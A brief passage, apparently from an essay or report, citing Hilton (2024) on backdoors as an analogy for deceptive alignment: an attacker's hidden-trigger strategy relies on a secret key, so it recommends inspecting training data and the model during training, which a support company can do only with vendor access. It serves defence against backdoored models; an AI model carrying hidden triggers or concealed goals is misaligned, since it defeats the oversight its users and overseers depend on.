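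The attacker's winning strategy in the game depends on a secret key, and a defender who knew the key could win. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, therefore recommends examining the training data and the model during training, when a hidden condition first appears. The support company could do this only if its vendor gave it access to both.
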